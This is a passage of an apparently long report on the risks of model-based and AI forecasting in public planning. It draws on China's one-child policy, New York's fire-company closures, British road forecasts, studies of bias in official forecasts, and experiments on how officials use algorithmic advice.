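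Stanford SCCEI's *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades* reports an estimate that the one-child policy accounts for 38% of China's fertility decline. The estimate comes from comparing Han Chinese families, who were subject to the limits, with ethnic minority families, who were largely exempt. It is hard to reconcile with the 70% figure, since a policy that began after 70% of the fall can explain at most 30% of it, unless fertility would otherwise have risen again or the two estimates cover different periods. The comparison may also understate the effect of birth limits, because exempt minorities also had fewer children during the 1970s campaign, partly by following their Han neighbours.

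Chinese officials claimed that the one-child policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the figure to a study done for the birth-planning commission in the late 1990s. Its researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rate from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between the line and the actual rate as births prevented. On that line, the 1998 rate would have been 28.4 births per thousand people, while the actual rate was about 15.6. But 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits averaged 22.0 by 1998, which would halve the gap for that year. The study estimated that 338 million births had been prevented since 1970. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the start to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the effects of the campaign before it.

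The policy's beginning and end therefore both rested on the same mistaken assumption, that fertility would barely have changed without state intervention. The assumption is also difficult to refute, because when the population did not reach the forecast 4.26 billion, officials could credit the policy.

#### The forecasts that kept it going

A later episode comes closest to the dangers of AI forecasting. The one-vote veto rewarded officials for low birth figures, so many hid births. Demographers knew this and adjusted the figures upwards. When surveys in 1991 and 1992 put fertility at 1.65 and 1.52 births per woman, most experts dismissed the results as too low. The 2000 census gave 1.22, but the government's working figure remained about 1.8. In 2007, an official research group concluded that fertility could easily rebound and that strict limits should continue.

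The demographer Guo Zhigang argued from 2004 that fertility had fallen below 1.5 by the late 1990s. Most of his colleagues disagreed, but later work using the 2020 census supports him. Guo and colleagues conclude that overestimating fertility delayed the relaxation of the policy by more than ten years. The policy's target had corrupted the data, and the correction for this was too large, which produced estimates that justified keeping the target.

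Another forecast delayed the policy that would have tested it. A team under the demographer Zhai Zhenwu estimated that if China allowed all couples two children in 2012, annual births would peak at 49.95 million and fertility at about 4.5. Other scholars' estimates were far lower. Alarmed, the government in 2013 extended the two-child allowance only to couples in which one partner was an only child, about 12% as many people as a universal policy would have covered. When it later let all couples have two children, births rose from 16.5 million in 2015 to about 18 million a year in 2016 and 2017. Some of the couples Zhai's team counted had grown too old to have children by then, but that can't account for a gap of more than 30 million births.

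#### Who could object

The policy had critics throughout, and some had evidence. Liang proposed allowing two children, with late marriage and a gap between births, and calculated that this would also keep the population to the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. *The Experiment of Eight Million People* (Riley 2017) recounts how Liang wrote to the birth-planning commission in 1984 and won permission from the premier and the party's general secretary to try this in one county, Yicheng. Similar pilots ran in three other areas, and the four pilots together covered about eight million people for some thirty years.

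The two-child pilots let planners compare alternative policies side by side, as they needed to. Riley finds that the pilots were popular and had good demographic and social results. Yet in 1988 the commission cut the number of experimental counties from 45 to 13, and the country did not adopt a two-child policy until 2015. When sixteen demographers proposed one in 2004, they kept the document private because they feared appearing to undermine the government. Yi says that decision-makers banned his book, which had predicted that fertility would fall to 1.47 births per woman by 2023 even without birth limits. His forecast was more accurate than the official ones, but still too high.

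China's case is strong evidence for false neutrality. The figure of 700 million depended on judgements about how rich people should be, how much land and water each person needed, and what a state may do to women to reach a population target, yet it looked like a finding. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, which helped give them authority. The mathematics included births per woman but not forced abortions. The case is equally strong evidence on contestability, although censorship did more damage in that respect than anything in the model. Yi contrasts it with India, where voters removed Indira Gandhi's government in 1977, two years after it imposed coercive family planning, ending the policy.

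The evidence on power is mixed. Song became a senior member of the government, but he depended on patrons who already wanted what he recommended. The birth-planning commission gained more power. It employed over 500,000 people by 2005, and it both enforced the limits and published the fertility estimates that justified them. Yi recalls its spokesman saying in 2007 that a fertility rate of 1.2 would make family-planning policies unnecessary. The projection influenced the births it predicted through state policy, not by persuading people who read it to have fewer children, and its lasting effect was on the data.

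### New York: the fire companies

#### The model and its measure

In the late 1960s, New York mayor John Lindsay hired RAND, a research organisation best known for military analysis, to help run the city. The number of fire alarms had risen steeply through the decade, and the fire department wanted to know where to station its companies, the crews that each operate an engine or a ladder truck.

Ideally the analysts would have calculated how many lives and buildings each company saved. They had no reliable way to do that, so they used a stand-in, the time that companies took to travel to a fire. Fire officers timed runs with stopwatches, and the analysts worked out how travel time depended on distance. Distance in turn followed a simple rule, published by Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum in 1973:

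average distance = k × √(A ÷ (n − b))

A is the area of a district, n the number of companies stationed there, b the average number already busy, and k a constant that depends mainly on the street layout. The rule forecasts how much the average distance will rise if one company closes.

The square root has a strong effect on where closures look cheap. Suppose two districts each cover eight square miles and k is 0.6:

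| District | Companies | Busy | Average distance | After closing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 4 | 0 | 0.85 miles | 0.98 miles |
| Crowded, ordinary night | 16 | 4 | 0.49 miles | 0.51 miles |
| Crowded, very bad night | 16 | 13 | 0.98 miles | 1.20 miles |

On an ordinary night, a closure in the crowded district adds about 0.02 miles, compared with 0.13 in the quiet one. A planner working from averages would therefore take companies from the crowded district, which in New York was often a poor one with many fires. On a very bad night, the same closure adds 0.22 miles, more than in the quiet district, and large fires spread on such nights.

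#### Closures, fires and blame

The city began disbanding and moving fire companies in 1972 and cut more during its fiscal crisis in 1975. Many of the lost companies had served the South Bronx and similar neighbourhoods, where fires were very frequent. According to the journalist Joe Flood's *The Fires* (2010), seven census tracts in the Bronx lost more than 97% of their buildings to fire and abandonment between 1970 and 1980.

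Flood blames bad data and the use of travel time as the measure. He writes that the stopwatch records were unreliable, and that the analysts concluded that traffic made little difference to an engine's speed, which few New Yorkers would have believed. Travel time also left out how many firefighters arrived, how tired they were and how fast fire moves through old tenements. A crowded district might have had several companies close together because one was never enough.

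Deborah and Rodrick Wallace go further in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), arguing that the closures turned a fire problem into an epidemic. In their account, without enough companies to contain them, fires destroyed whole buildings, neighbours left, landlords stopped maintaining half-empty blocks, and families crowded into nearby districts, where the process began again. They also link this upheaval to later outbreaks of tuberculosis and the spread of AIDS. If they are right about the fires, more accurate travel times could not have fixed the model, because it treated the number of fires as given when the closures were raising it.

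The case for other causes is considerable. Fires were increasing before the first closure. Manufacturing jobs were leaving, banks refused to lend in Black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods, and owners were abandoning buildings that cost more to run than they earned. Other American cities also had waves of fires in the 1970s without RAND's closures. The historian Bench Ansfield, in *Born in Flames* (2025), puts much of the blame on insurance arrangements that let landlords profit from burning their own property. Flood thinks arson's role was exaggerated, since by his figures it caused a small share of the fires.

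Comparing neighbourhoods can't easily show how much the closures affected fires, because the city closed companies where the formula found many of them close together, and in those places fires were also frequent and buildings were failing. It is reasonable to think that losing companies made serious fires worse, but how much worse is unknown.

#### Which dangers it shows

Of the four dangers, New York best illustrates false neutrality. Choosing average travel time as the measure, though it looks like a technical decision, means accepting that a minute saved in a neighbourhood of brick houses counts as much as a minute saved in a crowded tenement. The analysts knew it was their responsibility to make this choice visible. A RAND model that Kenneth Rider published in 1976 had an adjustable setting for the balance between the shortest average time for the whole city and equal times for its districts.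 Choosing that setting is a political decision, which a mayor hides by announcing only the resulting list of closures.

The case is weaker evidence that forecasting systems take power from officials. Flood reports that officials ignored the model when its results favoured closing fire companies in influential neighbourhoods. City Hall kept the final say and gained a scientific-looking reason for whichever closures it wanted. A system with little power of its own can therefore still do harm, because officials can apply its results only where people lack the influence to resist.

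Residents could not rerun the calculations, and those who won against a closure usually did so by other means. When the city closed Engine Company 212 in Williamsburg, Brooklyn, in 1975, neighbours occupied the firehouse for more than a year, until the city agreed to restore a fire service there. The closures may have changed the number of fires, but public knowledge of the forecast did not, because families deciding whether to leave the Bronx were not consulting RAND's travel times.

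### Britain: the 1989 road traffic forecasts

#### Predict and provide

In May 1989 Britain's Department of Transport forecast that road traffic in Great Britain would grow by between 83% and 142% from 1988 to 2025. The model linked car ownership to income, and driving to fuel prices and economic growth. It assumed that growth in ownership would slow as most households that wanted a car got one. The low and high figures came from pessimistic and optimistic assumptions about the economy.

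The department that made the forecast also built the roads, so the forecast reached ministers without a charismatic engineer to promote it. In the same month a white paper, *Roads for Prosperity*, roughly doubled the trunk-road programme to about £12 billion. Critics called the approach "predict and provide", meaning that the government would forecast how much people would want to drive and then build enough road for them to do so.

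The method relied on the department's usual assumption that people would make the same journeys whether or not it built the road. Under that assumption, a new road only moves existing traffic, and its main benefit is the time existing drivers save. But a faster road also attracts new traffic, which transport researchers call induced traffic. People drive to a more distant supermarket, switch from the train, or, after a few years, take a job or a house that would have been too long a drive on the old road.

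Suppose 50,000 vehicles a day take 20 minutes on a congested road, and a widening scheme will cut that to 12 minutes. The forecast benefit is 50,000 × 8 = 400,000 minutes a day. Now suppose the faster road attracts another 10,000 vehicles, and the extra traffic slows the journey to 16 minutes:

- existing drivers save 50,000 × 4 = 200,000 minutes
- new drivers gain about 10,000 × 4 ÷ 2 = 20,000 minutes, since some of them barely thought the trip worth making

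The total is 220,000 minutes, 45% less than the forecast, although traffic rose by only a fifth. On roads already nearly full, a modest increase in traffic can remove much of the reason for building.

#### The 1994 finding

Campaigners had argued for years that new roads create traffic, and London's orbital motorway, the M25, had filled up much faster than planners expected after it opened in 1986. In 1994 the government's Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment concluded in *Trunk Roads and the Generation of Traffic* that new roads can and do create traffic, probably quite extensively, though the amount varies widely from place to place. Phil Goodwin, a transport economist on the committee, later summarised the evidence as showing roughly 10% more traffic than expected on an improved road in the short term and 20% more in the longer term.

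Ministers accepted the finding. The programme was already in trouble because protesters were obstructing construction at places such as Twyford Down in Hampshire and the Treasury wanted savings. Successive governments cut it through the mid-1990s. In 1998 a new Labour government abandoned "predict and provide" as official policy and kept only a few dozen of the planned trunk-road schemes.

#### How the forecast turned out

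By the mid-2020s, traffic in Great Britain was 40 to 50% above its 1988 level. That growth was about half of the department's low forecast and about a third of its high one. The forecast range reflected uncertainty about the economy and fuel prices, but not the possibility that the model was wrong about how people would live.

Researchers still disagree about why traffic fell short of the forecast. Fuel taxes rose sharply in the 1990s, the 2008 financial crisis held down incomes, young adults became less likely to drive, and congestion, which the 1989 model did not allow for, put people off driving. Cancelling the roads may also have contributed, since new roads induce traffic. If so, the forecast helped to cause its own error, because it provoked opposition to the road programme, and the programme's collapse then held traffic down. Had the government built every planned road, traffic would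 probably have come closer to the forecast, and the department would have had better grounds for claiming that the forecast was right.

This makes Britain the clearest of the three cases of a forecast changing what it predicts. The forecast led to road building, which drew more traffic whether or not drivers had heard of the forecast. But extra traffic of 10 or 20% on improved roads is far too little to produce national growth of 83%, so even the full road programme would probably not have made the forecast come true by itself.

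The word "demand" made the forecasts seem neutral. Traffic depends on fuel tax, bus fares, parking and where councils allow houses, all of which governments control, so a forecast that holds these policies steady contains a decision to leave them alone. The forecasts were easier to contest than China's. The House of Lords had ruled in 1980 that objectors at a local inquiry could not insist on cross-examining officials about the forecasting method, but the assumption still fell within five years of the white paper, because outsiders could describe it in a sentence and a public committee was free to test it. Power was concentrated in one department, which made the forecasts, judged the schemes and spent the money. The department lost much of that power when ministers changed their minds, which would be harder for a minister with no other source of forecasts.

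### The trouble with famous failures

People write books about forecasts that went badly wrong, but not about an education department that forecast the number of primary-school pupils correctly and built the right number of classrooms. If a country made five thousand planning forecasts and one in a hundred led to disaster, historians could study all fifty disasters without learning that the other 4,950 forecasts were adequate. The three cases here show that a danger is possible and how it develops, but not whether officials without models would have done better. China's leaders considered a one-child limit before they saw a projection, and New York would have had to save money with or without a model.

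The errors also look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. British traffic grew faster in the 1980s than officials had forecast, so a cautious official in 1989 had some reason to raise the forecasts. Chinese demographers who adjusted fertility estimates upwards were right that officials were hiding births.

The models were also far simpler than present AI systems. Each had a few inputs and one or two decisive assumptions, such as constant fertility, average travel time or a fixed number of journeys, so a critic could identify the assumption and recalculate without it. John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh did this for China in 1985, when they showed that a two-child limit with spacing between births could bring fertility close to replacement. A language-model forecaster that reads thousands of documents and combines several answers has no comparable assumption for a critic to remove.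 However, it could quickly have found the countries whose birth rates fell without compulsion, and it could rerun the forecast for a road scheme under a hundred assumptions about induced traffic if asked.

More computing power would not have corrected the data. An AI system using China's official statistics in 2005 would have found report after report that put fertility at about 1.8, along with expert explanations of why the census figure of 1.22 was too low. To reach a different estimate, it would have had to give Guo Zhigang's work more weight than that of almost everyone else in his field.

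## Statistical studies of official forecasts: bias and its consequences

Studies of hundreds of official forecasts, including unremarkable ones, can show how often such forecasts are wrong. On average, governments have overestimated economic growth, budget balances and rail ridership.

The direction of forecast errors matters as much as their size. Suppose a finance ministry forecasts 3% growth four years in a row. If growth turns out to be 1%, 5%, 2% and 4%, the forecast is wrong every year, but the errors cancel out. If growth is 2% every year, the errors are smaller on average, but every forecast is too high, and after four years the economy is nearly 4% smaller than the plans assumed. Statisticians call a consistent error in one direction bias.

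### Budgets and growth

Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. According to a chart of his results in de Rugy's *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, the forecasts overstated the budget balance by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In an economy of £1 trillion, a government that expected to break even in three years would on average have to borrow £15 billion. The bias was larger in booms. Frankel's explanation is that a government that expects a boom to last sees no need to save.

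Over-optimistic growth forecasts can leave governments short of revenue. According to SUERF's *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, growth in European Union countries was about one percentage point lower than governments had planned three years earlier. If growth falls a point short for three years in a row, the economy ends up about 3% smaller than planned. If taxes are 40% of GDP, revenue then falls short by about 1.2% of GDP, while spending has usually gone ahead as planned.

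Budget rules can make the bias worse. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most euro countries with deficits above the EU limit of 3% of GDP forecast every year until the crisis of 2010 that they would soon be back under it. A government could temporarily satisfy the rule with an optimistic forecast, which is easier than raising taxes. Most of the data cover 1999 to 2011, so the financial crisis accounts for some of the average error, but it doesn't explain why countries over the limit kept forecasting that they would meet it.

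### Rail and road traffic

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl 2013, first published in 2005) is the best-known study of planning forecasts. It covers 210 transport projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998 at a cost of about $59 billion. For each project, it compares traffic in the first year of operation with the forecast that decision-makers had when they chose to build.

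| | Rail (25 projects) | Road (183 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average traffic compared with forecast | 51% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Projects more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21% |
| Projects more than 20% above forecast | None | 28% |

Road forecasts were often badly wrong, but they erred in both directions, as would be expected from honest uncertainty, while rail forecasts erred in one direction by predicting too many passengers. The rail figures exclude two German projects as outliers, and including them reduces the average shortfall to 39.5%. First-year counts may understate a rail line's eventual use, since passengers often take several years to get used to a new line, but road forecasts were also judged on first-year counts.

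Flyvbjerg and colleagues also collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects, some from project managers and some from researchers. For roads, the usual explanations were technical, such as outdated traffic counts. For rail, one of the two most common explanations was that somebody had deliberately slanted the forecast. Rail projects typically compete harder for public money, which gives promoters a reason to exaggerate. These explanations are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit the one-sided pattern of errors.

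Forecasts did not measurably improve over the 30 years, despite better methods. Danish road forecasts became much worse, with the average error rising from 3% to 55% in about a decade. After traffic fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, forecasters recalibrated their models and assumed that the change would last, but traffic then boomed. An AI system retrained on the latest data could make the same mistake.

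Rail projects also tend to cost more than forecast. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports an average cost overrun of 44.7% for rail, which compounds the effect of passenger shortfalls. Suppose the railway to the growing town is forecast to deliver £150 million of benefits for £100 million. If both forecasts were wrong by the average amount, and benefits were proportional to passenger numbers, it would deliver about £73 million of benefits for £145 million.

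Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting, which starts from how similar projects turned out instead of the details of the new one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked on a team whose members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months to write a school curriculum, but it took them eight years. After they made this estimate, somebody asked the expert among them how long comparable teams had taken. About 40% had given up, and the rest had needed seven to ten years.

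If planners forecast 4,000 passengers a day for the railway, the record of past rail projects suggests the actual number will be about 1,900, with a range of roughly 800 to 3,100 for one standard deviation either side. This calculation requires only a table of past projects and simple arithmetic, but it is difficult to persuade the people who want the railway to use it.

### Growth forecasts and later recessions

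Optimistic forecasts might be harmless, or even useful if they encourage firms to invest. Beaudry and Willems (2018) tested this in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, using forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends to governments in financial difficulty and forecasts growth for all its 189 members. In a survey the paper cites, 88% of national authorities agreed that these forecasts were their benchmark for judging economic prospects.

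From 1990 to 2016, the IMF's growth forecasts for the following year were 0.58 percentage points too high on average. Its members went through 1,094 recessions (years in which output per person fell), and the IMF forecast 258 of them a year ahead. It also forecast 198 recessions that did not happen.

Finding that recessions follow optimistic forecasts would be weak evidence that the forecasts caused them. If an unforeseen bank collapse causes a recession, growth falls and the earlier forecast looks too optimistic, even if it had no effect. To isolate the effect of the forecast, Beaudry and Willems needed a source of optimism unrelated to the country's economy.

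They found one in the way the IMF assigns its staff. A mission chief leads the team for each country and has a strong influence on its growth forecast. Some chiefs are habitually more optimistic than others, and the IMF moves them from country to country. The method has four steps:

1. Identify the chief for each country and year. Travel records and staff reports gave a name in about 80% of cases, 705 people in all, of whom 475 had led teams for more than one country.
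2. Measure how optimistic each chief usually is, after allowing for differences between countries and years.
3. Leave out the country under study. For a chief who has worked on Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, the optimism score for Rwanda uses only the Albanian and Thai forecasts, so Rwanda's own history can't affect it.
4. Use that score to predict how far the forecast for Rwanda will overshoot, then see whether recessions are more common three years later where the predicted overshoot is larger.

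Chiefs who were more optimistic in one country tended to be more optimistic in the next. A chief whose forecasts were one point more optimistic in other countries raised the average three-year error in the new country by about 0.1 points, a small but statistically clear effect. Beaudry and Willems then added a second source of optimism, the mood of the whole team, which they inferred from the team's forecast error one year ahead. The table shows what happens when a forecast overestimates average growth two and three years ahead by one point, as more than 40% of the forecasts did.

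| Event | Rise in its probability |
|---|---|
| Recession three years after the forecast | About 8 points, from a usual 25% |
| Fiscal crisis, such as a default | 8 to 9 points |
| Needing an IMF programme | About 9 points |
| Income per person lower than four years earlier | 23 to 27 points |

After a more optimistic forecast, growth is faster for about two years and slower from the fourth year on, and debt seems to be the reason. Private borrowing rises quickly, and public debt rises from the second year. Investment falls as a share of GDP, so the borrowed money mostly goes to consumption. The debt remains even if the expected income doesn't arrive. The forecast partly fulfils itself at first and later helps to make itself wrong, a pattern that the theory of performative prediction allows.

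The method assumes that a mission chief's optimism affects the economy only through the forecast. Mission chiefs also advise governments and negotiate loans, so an optimist might do harm by giving lenient advice, although Beaudry and Willems find it hard to imagine any route besides the forecast. A test of whether the two sources of optimism give consistent answers rejected consistency in the simplest version of the recession analysis (p = 0.037), but did not once the analysis allowed for debt, inflation and trade (p = 0.17). The link between overshooting and later recession also appears in simpler regressions that don't use the mission chiefs, so it doesn't depend entirely on this assumption.

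The effect disappears in advanced economies. Beaudry and Willems think this is because those countries have many other forecasts to use. If so, a biased forecast does the most harm where no other forecasts are available, and a government with few statisticians that adopted a single AI forecaster would be at greater risk.

### Independent forecasters

Many countries have tried to correct optimism in official forecasts by having a fiscal council, a public body that ministers do not direct, produce or check them. In an OECD presentation, *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, Casey (2026) compares such bodies to referees. In Chile, independent panels of experts estimate the long-run trends on which the budget is based. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms, and the government ran surpluses from 2002 to 2007 that it could spend in the next recession.

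*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) examined 55 countries in Europe and Latin America from 1998 to 2019 and found that fiscal councils reduced errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending. Governments created their councils in different years, so the paper could compare changes in accuracy in countries that had just gained a council with changes in countries that had not. A government that sets up a council may already have decided to be more honest, so the council may not account for all of the improvement. That explanation is less likely for the governments that EU law required to have one.

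Britain's OBR, whose forecasts chancellors use by default, is independent by law. A committee of MPs can veto the appointment of its chair, and the office regularly publishes a report on its own forecasting errors. Its forecasts have still been biased. Through the 2010s the OBR repeatedly forecast a recovery in productivity growth that didn't come, and in November 2025 it cut its estimate of future productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Independence removes the political motive for optimism, but forecasters still tend to expect a return to normal.

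Ministers can also bypass the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, and the government's borrowing costs jumped. The missing forecast was only one reason, but in 2024 Parliament gave the OBR the power to assess any package of that size whether or not the chancellor asks.

#### Costing party manifestos

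The Dutch planning bureau, the CPB, was founded in 1945 and has costed parties' election manifestos since 1986. Parties that choose to take part send in detailed proposals, and the bureau estimates their effects on the budget, jobs and household incomes against a common baseline. Parties can revise their proposals before the results are published. Opposition parties therefore get the same analysis as ministers, and voters can see which promises don't match the estimates.

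The CPB is formally part of the economics ministry, but government instructions bar ministers from interfering with its methods or conclusions. It also publishes descriptions of its models, so outside economists can dispute them. *Improving fiscal performance through fiscal councils* lists similar conditions for an effective council, including full autonomy within its remit and freedom to publish.

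Critics object that the CPB's model narrows political debate. If a party spends €1 billion on nursery education, most of the benefit arrives decades later or rests on evidence too thin for the model, so the costing mainly shows the expense. A tax cut that draws people into work shows a gain within a few years, so a party that wants a good result has a reason to choose it. Dutch commentators have long complained that parties write manifestos with the model in mind. Voters comparing two parties may also treat a projected difference of a few thousand jobs as fact, although it is much smaller than the model's uncertainty.

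The costings are conditional forecasts, and nobody can properly check their accuracy because Dutch governments are coalitions and no manifesto is ever enacted in full. Critics have to challenge the assumptions instead, which they can do only because the bureau publishes them. Parties can also refuse to take part. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom did so in 2023 and won the most seats, which suggests that the model's influence on voters has limits.

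### Machine learning against professional forecasters

In recent comparisons, AI has forecast about as accurately as professional economists at short range, though results vary widely by subject and period. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four language models released in 2025 could estimate 16 US economic indicators in the weeks before official publication. The score gives most weight to the indicators that move share prices most, with 0 for the median estimate of a panel of economists and 1 for perfect foresight. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three did worse. The models were better than the economists on production and housing but worse on inflation. In a later test, a team of AI agents that checked one another's work scored 0.020, while a single agent using the same model scored −0.080, largely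 because it predicted bigger surprises than occurred.

*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) compares forecasts up to a year ahead from several machine-learning methods with those from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of US economists. The table shows results for Goulet Coulombe's own method, which combines decision trees with simple linear relationships. Each figure is the typical error divided by that of a basic extrapolation of past values, so a figure below 1 means smaller errors than the extrapolation.

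| Forecast | Machine learning, 2007–2019 | Professionals, 2007–2019 | Machine learning, after COVID | Professionals, after COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, one quarter ahead | 0.67 | 1.07 | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| Unemployment, four quarters ahead | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.56 | 0.49 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 1.59 |
| GDP growth, four quarters ahead | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

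After the US central bank raised interest rates in 2022, the machine-learning models forecast a recession that never came, based on signals that had preceded earlier recessions. The professional forecasters did not predict a recession, but their inflation forecasts were much worse than the models', so neither was reliably better once conditions changed.

Simulations also forecast poorly in unusual years. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) reports a simulation of the Austrian economy whose average error in growth forecasts was 0.42 percentage points in five normal years, against 0.78 for the IMF. Over all nine years, the simulation's error was 1.22 points and the IMF's was 0.79. Planners can't use the simulation only in normal years, because nobody knows beforehand which years will be normal.

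The OECD says that Sweden's machine-learning model for GDP outperformed the country's official forecasts from before the pandemic, which is closer to a direct test against government forecasts. None of these comparisons covers forecasts three years ahead, where Frankel found the largest bias.

### Optimism in AI systems

An AI system has no electoral motive to bias its forecasts, and correcting a consistent bias takes only arithmetic. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) finds systematic errors in the bank's forecasts and tests several corrections, the simplest of which adjusts each new forecast by the average of recent errors. An AI system could apply such corrections to every department's figures, project by project. The benefit might not last, because if rail promoters learn that the ministry's system halves their passenger forecasts, they can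 double the figures before submitting them.

An AI forecasting system will pick up railway promoters' exaggerations if it trains on their business cases rather than on actual passenger counts. This is a real risk for language models because they learn mostly from text, and much of what people write about a new railway dates from before it opens, when its supporters are trying to get funding.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found that most language models lean towards good news. They asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. If a model gives a project a 60% chance of finishing on time and a 50% chance of finishing late, the answers add up to 110%, and the extra ten points count as optimism. Fourteen models were optimistic, by 4 to 17 points, and the other two, both from Anthropic, were pessimistic. The training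 that turns models into assistants shifted the lean in opposite directions for different model families. Warning OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about optimism removed only about a third of its lean.

This test measures consistency, not accuracy, and its scenarios are invented. When the question stated how often such projects succeed, the lean disappeared in every model. That part of the test was easy, because the models mostly repeated the number they were given. Still, the result suggests that planners should give an AI system the record of comparable projects before asking about a new one, as in reference class forecasting.

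Whoever commissions a forecast can also bias it, even unintentionally. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, had a small OpenAI model score the tone of large companies' calls with investors. When they added a sentence saying that the scores would later help to predict share prices, the model scored the same text differently. The new scores predicted share prices better for the period covered by the model's training data, but no better afterwards. A system may likewise forecast different passenger numbers if an official tells it that the forecast is for a railway business case, though nobody has tested this in that setting.

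A ministry can also bias a forecast by running it with several equally defensible settings and publishing only the result it prefers. If it does ten runs and the results vary with a standard deviation of 10%, the highest will on average be about 15% above the mean of all possible runs, and a reviewer checking its assumptions will find nothing wrong. Officials with a spreadsheet can do this too, but each run takes them days, while an AI system can do hundreds in an afternoon. The ministry could prevent this by fixing the settings in advance and publishing every run.

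## Experiments: what officials do with algorithmic advice

Governments usually answer worries about a flawed forecast by promising that a person will review it. That review works as a check only if the reviewer tends to accept the forecast when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Few of these experiments have tested serving officials, and all have used tasks much quicker than planning a railway.

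### Two ways to misuse advice

| | Reviewer follows it | Reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias includes acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a planner never checks a town's flood risk because the forecast doesn't mention flooding. Algorithm aversion, the neglect of useful advice, can do as much damage. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their computer system's correct identification of it as civilian.

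Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones in ten quick tasks. After answering, the cadets usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong, at random. The comparison group was 702 university-educated members of the public under 26, from nine countries.

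The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They did so nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that it was still being tested, but this information hardly affected the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the differences between the groups. But the cadets were also better at the task, so they had more reason to trust their first answer. They identified 77% of the practice images correctly, compared with 52% for the public. They also took the test in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, while the public took it in 2022.

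An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) adds that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. Long-range planning is complex, and planners have usually changed jobs before anyone can hold them to account.

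### Caseworkers and a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food aid but don't decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food aid rules. A control group worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

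Caseworkers working alone answered 49% of questions correctly. Help from the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73% correct) raised their score by 8 percentage points, and help from the most accurate (96 to 100%) raised it by 27, to 76%. That is still about twenty points below what they would have scored by copying every chatbot answer. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

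Wrong suggestions also did harm, cutting accuracy by about two-thirds on easy questions (those that at least three-quarters of the control group answered correctly). The caseworkers both rejected good suggestions and followed bad ones because they couldn't tell them apart. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they reported following it about 70% of the time however good it was.

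The results allow a rough calculation of what the review was worth. On the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time alone, 73% after a correct suggestion and 18.5% after a wrong one. If a chatbot is right on a share *a* of such questions, then

accuracy after review = 0.73a + 0.185 × (1 − a)

This is higher than 38% once *a* passes about 0.36, so even a poor chatbot helps. Once *a* passes about 0.41, it is lower than *a* itself, so copying every chatbot answer would have been more accurate than letting a caseworker judge the answers.

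This doesn't mean ministers should copy their forecaster. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a reviewer might be worth having to catch one disastrous recommendation in a hundred. The researchers also knew how accurate each chatbot was, whereas nobody knows how accurate a forecast for 2045 is.

### Advice that officials already agree with

In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, the 904 participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority,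 whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

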